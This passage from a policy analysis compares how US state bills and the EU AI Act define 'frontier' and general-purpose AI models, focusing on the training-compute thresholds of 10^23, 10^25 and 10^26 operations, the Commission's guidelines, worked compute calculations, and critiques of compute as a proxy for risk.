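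| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Broad models able to do dangerous tasks; separate reporting trigger at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Rescinded January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Any AI model above 10^26 and $100 million; fine-tuned versions from 3 × 10^25 and above $10 million | None | Vetoed September 2024 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | Any AI model above 10^26 and $100 million; distilled versions above $5 million | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Signed December 2025, since replaced |
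| SB 53, California, 2025 | Foundation models above 10^26, later training included | Over $500 million revenue for "large" developers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| S. 2630, Massachusetts | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Pending as of June 2026 |
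| Great American AI Act | As in SB 53, with small changes of wording | Over $50 million revenue for any developer, over $500 million for "large" ones | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| H.B. 4668, Michigan | Models with over $5 million of computing | Over $100 million spent on computing in 12 months | Pending as of June 2026 |

### How the wording got from one text to the next

Much of the copying was probably straightforward. Adams and colleagues interviewed legislative staff and found that drafters often reuse whole definitions while knowing little about the assumptions behind them. The bills show many signs of this kind of copying. SB 1047 opened with findings that California leads the world in AI and that the technology could help with "wildfire forecasting and prevention". SB 53 repeated both. The New York amendments say that New York leads the world and also mention wildfires, which are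 a much bigger concern in California. Another Illinois bill, SB 3261, repeats SB 53's finding about smaller companies nearly word for word.

Plans in other states also have names resembling CalCompute, California's plan for a public computing cluster. An Illinois bill of February 2026, summarised by BillTrack50 (2026), proposed "ILCompute", and State House News Service's *Slate of AI Regulation Bills Released to Senate* (2025) reports plans for a "MassCompute". The Massachusetts Legislature's text of S. 2630 has the "secretary of elder affairs" certify the revenue estimate that limits spending from a fund. That official has no obvious role in AI policy, so the passage is probably left over from an unrelated bill.

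Legislators can also borrow a definition by referring to another statute. Illinois gives "artificial intelligence" the meaning it has in the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act. Adams and colleagues find that drafters most often refer to the definition of AI in a 2018 defence act. The federal draft instead writes out four of that definition's five parts and omits the one on systems "designed to act rationally".

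New York and Illinois copied the wording of California's definition of "frontier model" into their own laws. If California changes the number in its definition after one of the yearly reviews that SB 53 requires, the numbers in the other two laws will stay the same until each state changes its own. SB 53 also requires the officials who recommend updates to align with any federal definition, as far as that fits the law's purposes. If Congress passed a modified version of California's definition, the modifications could end up in California law.

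The same people and organisations also worked on several of the texts. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Rishi Bommasani, first author of the Stanford report on foundation models, co-wrote the California working group's report and was vice-chair of another working group on the EU code. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. According to Adams and colleagues, Anthropic endorsed the bill after being substantively involved in it, while OpenAI and some industry groups opposed its obligations. CSIS reports that state lawmakers also coordinated with one another. These connections help explain why the same ideas recurred, but they don't show who supplied which words.

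The governors' objections had a more visible effect. Newsom's veto led to SB 53, and Hochul's memorandum led New York to adopt SB 53's text. A governor who wants changes quickly has good reason to prefer wording that another governor has already signed and that companies are already preparing to follow. Newsom encouraged this by presenting SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts. But agreement among three states is weak evidence that the definition is good, because California's legislature spent two years arguing over it and the other two states mostly copied the result.

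### Did the definition come from Brussels?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad, either because companies find it easier to follow them everywhere or because other governments copy them. Adams and colleagues' family tree of AI definitions could suggest this effect, as it puts Executive Order 14110, SB 53 and the RAISE Act in a line that begins with the AI Act's "general-purpose AI". CSIS argues instead that the American and European texts developed in parallel between late 2023 and 2025, as many of the same experts, companies and advocacy groups took part in both.

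CSIS has a much stronger case about the compute threshold. Biden signed his order before EU negotiators had settled the AI Act's rules for these models, and CSIS reports that the order's threshold became a benchmark for the negotiators. Any influence therefore ran from the US to the EU. The EU then chose 10^25, which no American text has adopted. American drafters also did not adopt the EU's broader list of risks or the Commission's power to designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. The order's focus on weapons and cyberattacks came from American security policy.

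SB 53's definition of "foundation model" probably came from the European Parliament. The Parliament's negotiating position on the AI Act, adopted in June 2023, defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". SB 53 has the same three conditions in the same order and in nearly the same words. Both texts use "distinctive", whereas the Stanford report refers to "downstream" tasks and the final AI Act to "distinct" ones. "Distinctive" is a slightly odd word here, so two drafters are unlikely to have chosen it independently. Adams and colleagues also think that the EU debate influenced this part of SB 53.

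EU negotiators later replaced the Parliament's definition with "general-purpose AI model". Three American states have therefore enacted wording that the EU considered and discarded, and combined it with a number from a rescinded American order. The states borrowed from Brussels, but this is hardly a Brussels effect in Bradford's sense, because the wording never became part of an EU rule that companies had to follow.

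Parallel development is a good explanation for the similar duties on both sides of the Atlantic, such as publishing a safety framework and assessing severe risks. It does not explain the American definitions, which legislators copied from one another in an order that is fairly clear from the bills. This fits CSIS's own comparison, in which it found that the texts largely agree on how to govern a model but differ on which models to govern.

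The clearest sign of European influence on American duties for AI developers is in an Illinois bill, SB 3444. It would have let a developer meet one of the bill's main requirements partly by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, and the equivalent clause in its engrossed text accepts only federal rules as a substitute.

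## General-purpose AI in the EU: open words narrowed by guidance

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model contains no number, whereas American legislators used one to define "frontier model". The Act's definition relies on words such as "significant" and "competently". The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, narrowed their meaning in 2025 through non-binding guidelines. The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations only helps decide which GPAI models belong in the upper tier, where the rules are stricter.

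### How the category entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no category for general-purpose AI. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, added one to its own text after Slovenia's draft of November 2021. *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that the Council's 2022 wording dealt with cases where someone integrates such technology into another system that may then become high-risk. The Council still focused mainly on uses, although its new term described an ability.

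ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, reports that such large models led lawmakers to add separate rules for models alongside those for systems. In April 2023 a group of researchers, with more than 50 co-signatories, published a brief that recommended the Council's broad definition and warned against limiting the category of general-purpose AI to chatbots and large language models. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* summarises the brief.

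In June 2023, the European Parliament chose a different term, "foundation model", and proposed duties for every provider of such models. France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules on the models themselves. The compromise of 8 December 2023 combined the Council's term "general-purpose" with the Parliament's focus on models, and divided the models into two tiers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) sums up the change as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk.

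A few months before the compromise, Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, described fitting general-purpose AI into the Act as "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole". The law was first built around intended uses, and then had to cover models without any. The negotiators solved this problem by classifying these models by their ability instead of their use, but somebody then had to define that ability.

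A provider's duties depend on how its model is classified. According to the European Commission, providers in the lower tier must document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Open-source providers can be exempt from some of these duties. Providers in the upper tier must also notify the Commission, test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

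The Parliament's word "distinctive", which California borrowed, survives in recitals 98 and 99, although not in Article 3(63), which defines a GPAI model.

### The words of Article 3(63)

*Recital 97* of the EU AI Act calls for the notion of a general-purpose AI model to be "clearly defined" for legal certainty. But in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission observes that the Act's definition lists relevant factors "in a general manner", without specific criteria that a company could use to assess its model.

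The definition mentions training on a large amount of data with self-supervision but does not require it, because the phrase "including where" introduces it as a typical case. A model trained entirely by trial and error could therefore qualify. SB 53, by contrast, covers only models trained on a broad data set.

A GPAI model must display "significant generality". *General-purpose AI models*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that companies can deploy such models for various purposes, which adds little to the name. "Significant" implies that a model can have some generality and still not qualify, but the Act provides no scale. Recital 98 comes closest, treating models as general enough if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained by self-supervision on "a large amount of data", but it doesn't define "large".

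The model must also be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The word "capable" makes this a test of ability, so a developer cannot take a general model out of the category by selling it only as a customer-service assistant. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how many tasks make a wide range.

They don't explain "competently" either. A model might perform a task competently if it does as well as an average worker, if customers will pay for the result, or if it is no worse than other current models. By the last standard, a model that was competent on release could stop being competent two years later without having changed.

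It is also unclear what the generality requirement adds to the requirement that a model can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission treats them as separate conditions, and a model must meet both to be a GPAI model. But none of its examples is a model that meets only one, and in practice it seems to apply a single test of breadth.

The rest of the definition causes less trouble. It applies regardless of how the model is released, but requires that other companies can integrate the model into a variety of systems. It excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion does not cover a model that a company never sells but needs for serving its customers, because the Commission counts such internal use as placing the model on the market.

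### A compute figure for generality

The European Commission began to narrow these words in April 2025 with its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*. It thought that the models had too many potential uses to list the qualifying tasks precisely, and that benchmarks (standard tests of ability) were "still too immature" to classify models reliably. It conceded that training compute was an "imperfect proxy" but preferred it for legal certainty, since even a small company can estimate it fairly easily. These are good reasons for using compute, but they don't justify any particular threshold.

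The April paper proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training took more than 10^22 operations. The Commission chose this figure because it considered 10^22 operations typical for a model with a billion parameters, the size given in recital 98. In July the final guidelines raised the figure to 10^23, which the Commission now considered typical for that size.

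The Commission's training-compute figure rose tenfold in three months because the Commission changed its list of example models, not because billion-parameter models had come to need more compute. It removed several models that universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, which it no longer considered representative of what the Act should cover. The choice is defensible, but it shows how much the figure depends on which models one regards as typical.

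Two of the eight anonymous models on the final list show how loosely the threshold matches recital 98. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the recital's number, is below the threshold because training it on 3.3 trillion tokens took an estimated 7.5 × 10^22 operations. A model with 600 million parameters is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

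For an image generator on the list, the Commission estimated compute from the hardware instead:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the share of that speed the chips reached. The developer had reported 200,000 chip-hours, which is 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. If H is 3 × 10^14 and U is 50 percent, the total is about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, just above the threshold. If U is 45 percent instead, the total is just below it. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so a company near a threshold has some latitude.

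The final test, which the Commission calls an "indicative criterion", covers outputs as well as compute. The model must be able to generate language, as text or speech, or to generate images or video from text. The Commission put language first because a model that can use language can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission found no other type of output that brings such a wide range of abilities.

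CERRE objects that "unidimensional" compute thresholds depart significantly from the technological neutrality of the original proposal. Adding output types partly addresses this objection, but it also ties the definition more closely to the products of 2025. Singapore's framework on generative AI, as Schwab and colleagues describe it, relies on output alone, so it covers small generative tools, which the EU's compute figure at least excludes, but not general models that generate no content.

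The compute threshold still leaves many models in the lower tier. When the guidelines appeared, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models trained with that much compute, and another 126 that might have been.

### Exceptions in both directions

In exceptional cases, the criterion gives way to a direct test of whether the model has generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model must have both qualities to be a GPAI model, whether or not it meets the criterion.

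Most of the Commission's examples are narrow models trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold. A model that transcribes speech meets the criterion because it generates text, but it falls outside the definition if it can do nothing else competently. The Commission also excludes models that only read text aloud, sharpen images, repair damaged images or compose music, for the same reason. Chess and weather models don't meet the criterion, because they generate none of the listed outputs.

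The image-sharpening example contains a small mistake, though the model is outside the definition either way. According to the guidelines, the model meets the criterion because it "can generate images". But the criterion in the final version requires a model to generate images from text, which an image sharpener doesn't do. The reasoning fits the April draft, which covered any model that generated images, and the Commission seems to have kept it after changing the test.

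The music example is harder to justify. Recital 99 names large generative models as a typical example of GPAI and mentions audio alongside text, images and video. The Commission accepts that a text-to-image model may qualify, because varied pictures can serve many tasks. In the guidelines, it does not explain why it treats composing songs from text as a narrow set of tasks, even though film-makers, advertisers and game studios might use the songs in just as many ways.

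In April the Commission suggested that a model trained only on code could fall outside the definition, because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit this example and add a footnote stating that "text" includes code. A code-only model above the threshold therefore meets the criterion, and its developer would have to argue for an exception without support from the guidelines.

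The Commission comes closest to explaining "competently" in an example about a model that generates sound effects. The model can also produce speech, but the quality is so low that the content is inconsistent even over a brief conversation, so the Commission does not count this as a further competent ability. The example suggests a minimum, but a very low one. Disputes are more likely over a transcription model that can also summarise text rather badly. For such a model, the guidelines provide only the condition that it is outside the category if it can competently perform only narrow tasks.

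### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a GPAI model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Read literally, this would cover only models level with the leader. The Commission reads it as covering any model "amongst the most advanced", but does not say how many models that includes. It also expects the required level to rise as models improve.

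A developer could hardly apply such a comparison to a model it had not yet trained. Article 51(2) therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Developers can at least apply this rule in advance, however well compute tracks capability. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU and South Korea combine a definition with a numerical trigger. South Korea's trigger is higher, so some models are in the EU's upper tier but outside the Korean category.

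For the upper tier, the Commission counts compute more broadly than for the 10^23 figure, which covers only operations that directly update the model's parameters. A developer must also count, for example, the compute it used to generate private synthetic training data. If it generated 100 samples and kept the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of GPAI models and can spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

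Under Article 51, high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model as a "GPAI model with systemic risk". Despite the name, no separate check for systemic risk is required, and the definition of systemic risk refers back to the same capabilities. Critics can fairly call this circular in effect, although it is not strictly circular, because high-impact capabilities are defined by comparison with other models. Evidence of harm becomes relevant mainly when a provider contests the classification.

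Karathanasis, in *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the GPAI Code of Practice*, finds that "high-impact" and "significant impact" are redundant, and that using both could cause confusion about where the risk comes from and how far its effects on the market must extend. Tech Policy Press's *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* criticizes the Act for treating systemic risk as a settled regulatory concept when experts still dispute it. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes uncertainty permanent by using "systemic risk" as a placeholder for what nobody yet knows about these models.

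Carey's description is persuasive but not obviously an objection, because legislators who want precautions before anyone can prove a danger need a category that doesn't depend on proof. The redundant wording is harder to defend, because it gives a provider's lawyers more to argue about and seems to add no protection. Most developers can largely set these problems aside, since the compute presumption lets them count operations without deciding what a systemic risk is.

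### Contesting the presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run begins, and a notification may be due before the model exists.

Under Article 52(2), the provider can argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks. The most promising argument is that the model will not be among the most advanced. The provider can support this with benchmark results or with forecasts based on smaller models. The Commission strongly advises it to include details such as the model's size, data and training methods. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's training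 compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

In the Commission's view, a model with good filters still poses systemic risks, which its provider must keep managing, so safeguards cannot be used to argue that the risks are absent. Executive Order 14110 took the same approach to dual-use models. A provider could in principle still accept that its model has high-impact capabilities and deny that they create any systemic risk. But systemic risk is defined through those same capabilities, so it is difficult to think of an argument that would work without relying on safeguards, and the guidelines give no example.

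A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the upper-tier duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially. The provider can see and respond to a draft decision before the Commission rejects its arguments.

The main argument should become easier to make as the frontier advances. If the leading models use 10^27 operations, a new model at 1.2 × 10^25 will probably be well behind them. Article 52 still describes success as exceptional, which will be awkward if most new models above the threshold are ordinary. A model that was among the leaders when its provider notified the Commission, but has since fallen behind, is in a worse position because the Commission judges capabilities "at the time of notification" and the guidelines do not describe how such a model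 could later escape the classification.

### Designation

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria: parameters, data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, reach in the EU market and number of registered end-users. A model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model could therefore be a candidate for designation because it is popular, even if it is not especially capable.

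A designated provider can ask for reassessment after six months, and again six months after any refusal, if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons". The Commission can also use designation against a provider that failed to notify it as required.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies these provisions to ESM3, a model for designing proteins. ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. The paper argues that the Commission could designate it anyway because of its specialised inputs and outputs and its state-of-the-art ability in protein design. Annex XIII supports this argument because it lists biological sequences as an example of a relevant type of input or output and refers to the state of the art for each type.

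The greater difficulty is that only a GPAI model can be in the upper tier. ESM3 generates neither language nor pictures, so it does not meet the guidelines' criterion. To include it, the Commission would have to treat it as an exception with significant generality. That would be hard to reconcile with the guidelines' example of a model built specifically for weather or physical systems, which is outside the definition if it can do only that competently. The EU's category is a poor fit for biological models, which may be dangerous without being general. Executive Order 14110 covered them more directly, with a separate threshold for models trained on biological data.

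### Modifying another company's model

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under Recital 97, this can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the company that modifies a model becomes a provider. According to the Commission, it does so only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than one-third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

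The fraction is relative because a given amount of extra training data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary GPAI model has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model was in the upper tier, the Commission presumes the modified model is too, and the company takes on the upper-tier duties.

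If the company does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses one-third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, or one-third of 10^23 for any other GPAI model.

The April draft used fixed figures throughout, a third of 10^22 and a third of 10^25 operations. It also had a rule for models that crossed 10^25 only because of a modification. Suppose the original developer used 9 × 10^24 operations and another company added 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Under the draft, the second company would have had the upper-tier duties if it could reasonably be expected to know how much compute the original developer had used. Under the final guidelines, the second company is not a provider because it added less than a third of the original 9 × 10^24, and the original developer's model stays below the threshold. It is unclear who, if anyone,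 would have to assess the modified model's risks.

The one-third rule does not apply when the original developer trains its own model further. The Commission treats everything after the main training run as part of the same model, so it adds the compute from further training to the model's total.

### One model through every step

Suppose a company called Alder plans to train a text model with 150 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, mostly from the internet. The usual formula gives 6 × 1.5 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

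- **Is it a GPAI model?** It will generate text, and its compute is 180 times the 10^23 figure. Broad training data makes an exception for narrow models very unlikely, so Alder has the lower-tier duties once it puts the model on the EU market.
- **Is it in the upper tier?** The estimate exceeds 10^25, so the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Alder must notify the Commission within two weeks of making the estimate, giving the figure and its method.
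- **Can Alder rebut the presumption?** It submits forecasts showing that the model will score well below the leading ones. If the Commission accepts them, the model will be an ordinary GPAI model. Suppose that it finds the forecasts unconvincing and rejects them.
- **Does a modifier become a provider?** A second company, Birch, obtains the model and trains it further for legal work with 4 × 10^24 operations. One-third of Alder's compute is 6 × 10^24, so Birch is below the indicator and does not become a provider.

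Now suppose Alder has kept its compute secret and Birch cannot estimate it. The threshold becomes one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Birch has exceeded it and becomes the provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk, although it has done the same work on the same model.

Birch therefore has good reason to look for an estimate. Alder must give it information about the model's architecture, parameters and data, because companies that build on a model are entitled to this. But the Commission's FAQ mentions computational resources only among the information that a provider must keep for the authorities. Alder may therefore not have to share the computing figure that determines whether Birch has the heaviest duties in this part of the Act.

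### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus but did not change these definitions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes the definitions in Article 3 only by rewriting "safety component" and adding two categories of smaller companies. It does not amend Articles 51 and 52 or Annex XIII. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight changes to prioritise, none of which are to the GPAI definitions.

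The legislators rewrote the definition of "safety component" because the old one lacked "the necessary clarity" for providers to tell whether their systems qualified. "Competently" has the same problem, but the Commission's compute figure had probably made fixing it seem less urgent.

The amendments also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model. Whether a model meets the GPAI definition can therefore determine which regulator supervises a product built on it, as well as the duties of the model's provider.

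The thresholds have not changed either. Schwab and colleagues still gave 10^25 as the EU's figure in August 2026, though the European Commission can change it by delegated act. The Commission's official publication page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers the July 2025 text in all 24 official languages. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it is free to read "competently" differently.

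## What a training-compute threshold catches and misses

The EU and three American states are concerned about what models can do, but their laws use the number of operations in training to determine which models are covered. This is mainly because a developer can estimate training compute months before the run begins, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. If a law requires a developer to protect a model from theft during training, the developer has to know before training starts that the law applies.

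*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for this kind of threshold. Training compute is easy to calculate, and companies already plan it carefully before committing tens of thousands of chips. Outsiders could also check it without seeing the model's design or data. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations would occupy more than 50,000 of them for ten weeks, enough for a cloud company to notice the customer.

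Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming rather optimistically that an H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour. These estimates exclude staff and experiments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can manage frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, so a rule on such runs burdens few people.

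Compute is less closely linked to danger. More compute generally reduces a model's prediction errors, a model with fewer errors is generally more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. Each step holds only on average, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Thresholds appeal to drafters because they offer legal certainty. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that a threshold could clarify policies that refer only to "advanced systems". Two people who count operations by the same rules should agree on whether a model is above the threshold, but a model above it may still be harmless.

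### Three models and three thresholds

The usual formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, gives these totals for three text models of standard design:

- 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens: 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 6.3 × 10^24
- 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25
- 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26

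| Model | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | EU | California now; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | No | No | GPAI model, lower tier | Not covered |
| 405 billion | Yes | Yes | No | Presumed to be in the upper tier | Not covered |
| 1 trillion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Presumed to be in the upper tier | Frontier model |

The 405-billion-parameter model has the same total training compute as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI also puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Only the largest model counts as a frontier model in the three states, and its developer has the heaviest duties only if the developer also passes the revenue test.

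Later training can move a model into a higher legal category. The 70-billion model would need another 3.7 × 10^24 operations, about 60 percent of its original run, to reach the EU's upper tier. The 405-billion model would need another 6.2 × 10^25, more than one and a half times its original run, to count as a frontier model in California.

At Heim and Koessler's prices, the three runs would cost about $4.4 million, $27 million and $84 million. The largest model would have fallen outside California's vetoed SB 1047, which required a cost above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations. The smallest would fall just below the $5 million threshold in Michigan's bill. A modest change in chip rental prices could reverse both results, which is a good reason to prefer thresholds based on operations.

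The model's design also affects which category it falls into. If the trillion-parameter model activates only 50 billion parameters for each token, as a "mixture of experts" model might, training it on the same text takes 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations. That moves it from California's frontier category to the EU's lower tier, although it still has a trillion parameters. It would probably be less capable than the standard version, but not twenty times less capable.

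### Counting the models above each threshold

The number of models above the lowest threshold, 10^23 operations, has grown fastest. Epoch AI found only two such models in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above the threshold.

Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 and another 22 that it could not rule out. CSIS, citing Epoch AI's tracking as of May 2026, gives three known models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. That total of about 18 is lower than the 33 of a year earlier, and since models don't lose training compute, the two counts must use different rules for inclusion. CSIS describes its figures as covering notable models currently on the market.

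Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts much larger numbers. It first estimates the biggest training run of each future year from spending on hardware, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then forecasts how many notable models developers will release, and distributes their training compute below that maximum in roughly the pattern seen since 2010. Finally, it counts the models above each threshold.

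| Start of year | Notable models above 10^26, median forecast |
|---|---|
| 2026 | About 10 |
| 2027 | About 30 |
| 2028 | About 80 |
| 2030 | 235 |

The median forecast assumes that the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. When Epoch AI tested the method on data up to 2022, its predictions for 2024 were off by an average of five models at each threshold. The forecast counts a model and its later-trained versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a single entry. A law that treated each version as a new model would cover more models.

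Sexton projects that in 2030 there will be 239 notable models above 10^26 and 357 above 10^25. If these projections are right, two-thirds of the notable models in the EU's upper tier will also be frontier models in California, and the tenfold difference between the thresholds will matter much less than it does now. Maldonado cites the projections in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, and objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred.

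Growth in training compute has changed which models the thresholds cover. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations, so the EU's threshold covered models at the frontier and the American one covered only models beyond it. The largest known training run is now Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI. The American threshold therefore covers existing leading models, and the EU's also covers models well below the frontier.

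### Why the counts are unreliable

The forecast was about ten models trained with more than 10^26 operations at the start of 2026, but CSIS reports only three known models above that level as of May.

Part of the shortfall may be real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute in pre-training (the main training run) than GPT-4.5. Companies were short of chips, and for a time they could get similar gains more cheaply by improving models after pre-training. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, expected no pre-training run of 10^27 operations until 2027.

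The count of three known models trained with 10^26 operations or more is almost certainly too low. None of the three is Anthropic's, yet Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Much of that must go on serving customers and on experiments, but a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, less than 1 percent of the total.

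Companies have also become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that developers no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training duration of several of the largest systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Without those figures, outsiders cannot apply the formula.

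Epoch AI then has to estimate compute from hardware, reported costs or test scores. It called its estimates high-precision for only nine of the 33 models on its 2025 list, none of them from those three companies. In its wider database, it treats "likely" figures as accurate to within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. The EU and US thresholds differ by only a factor of 10.

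Epoch AI checked the estimates based on test scores against models whose compute it knew, and they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One Llama 3 model took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, the same as the 70-billion model above, but its scores suggested 2 × 10^25, which put it in the wrong EU tier. The 2025 list had GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, whereas CSIS counts GPT-4.5 as above 10^26 and leaves out Claude Opus 4. Among the models on the 2025 list, the two sources agree only that Grok 3 is above 10^26.

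A developer knows how much compute it used to train a model, so its duties apply even if it keeps the figure secret. But legislators can't tell how many models a threshold covers, and outsiders are unlikely to notice if a developer fails to report one. Cloud companies could in principle check reported compute, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify it.

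### Capability that the count leaves out

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail". Much of her argument is about ways to make a model more capable without more training compute, and there are now two more years of evidence on those methods.

**Better algorithms and data.** On a public leaderboard of open models, Hooker found that the average score of the best models with under 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 percent in about two years. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. These comparisons are weaker than they look because Hooker measures size in parameters, while the legal thresholds are set in operations. A small model trained on a huge amount of text can use more compute than a larger one, as with the 600-million-parameter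 model in the Commission's examples.

As training becomes more efficient, models with the same abilities can fall below a fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. If an ability took 10^26 operations in late 2023, when Biden signed his order, three years later it would take about 1.7 × 10^25 at the slower rate, which is still in the EU's upper tier, or 7 × 10^23 at the faster rate, far below that tier. California's threshold would miss the model in either case.

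Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a small model distilled from a large one can be nearly as capable and still take fewer than 10^25 operations to train. The EU could still classify such a model based on other evidence of its capabilities. American state laws have no such alternative, now that New York has dropped its distillation clause.

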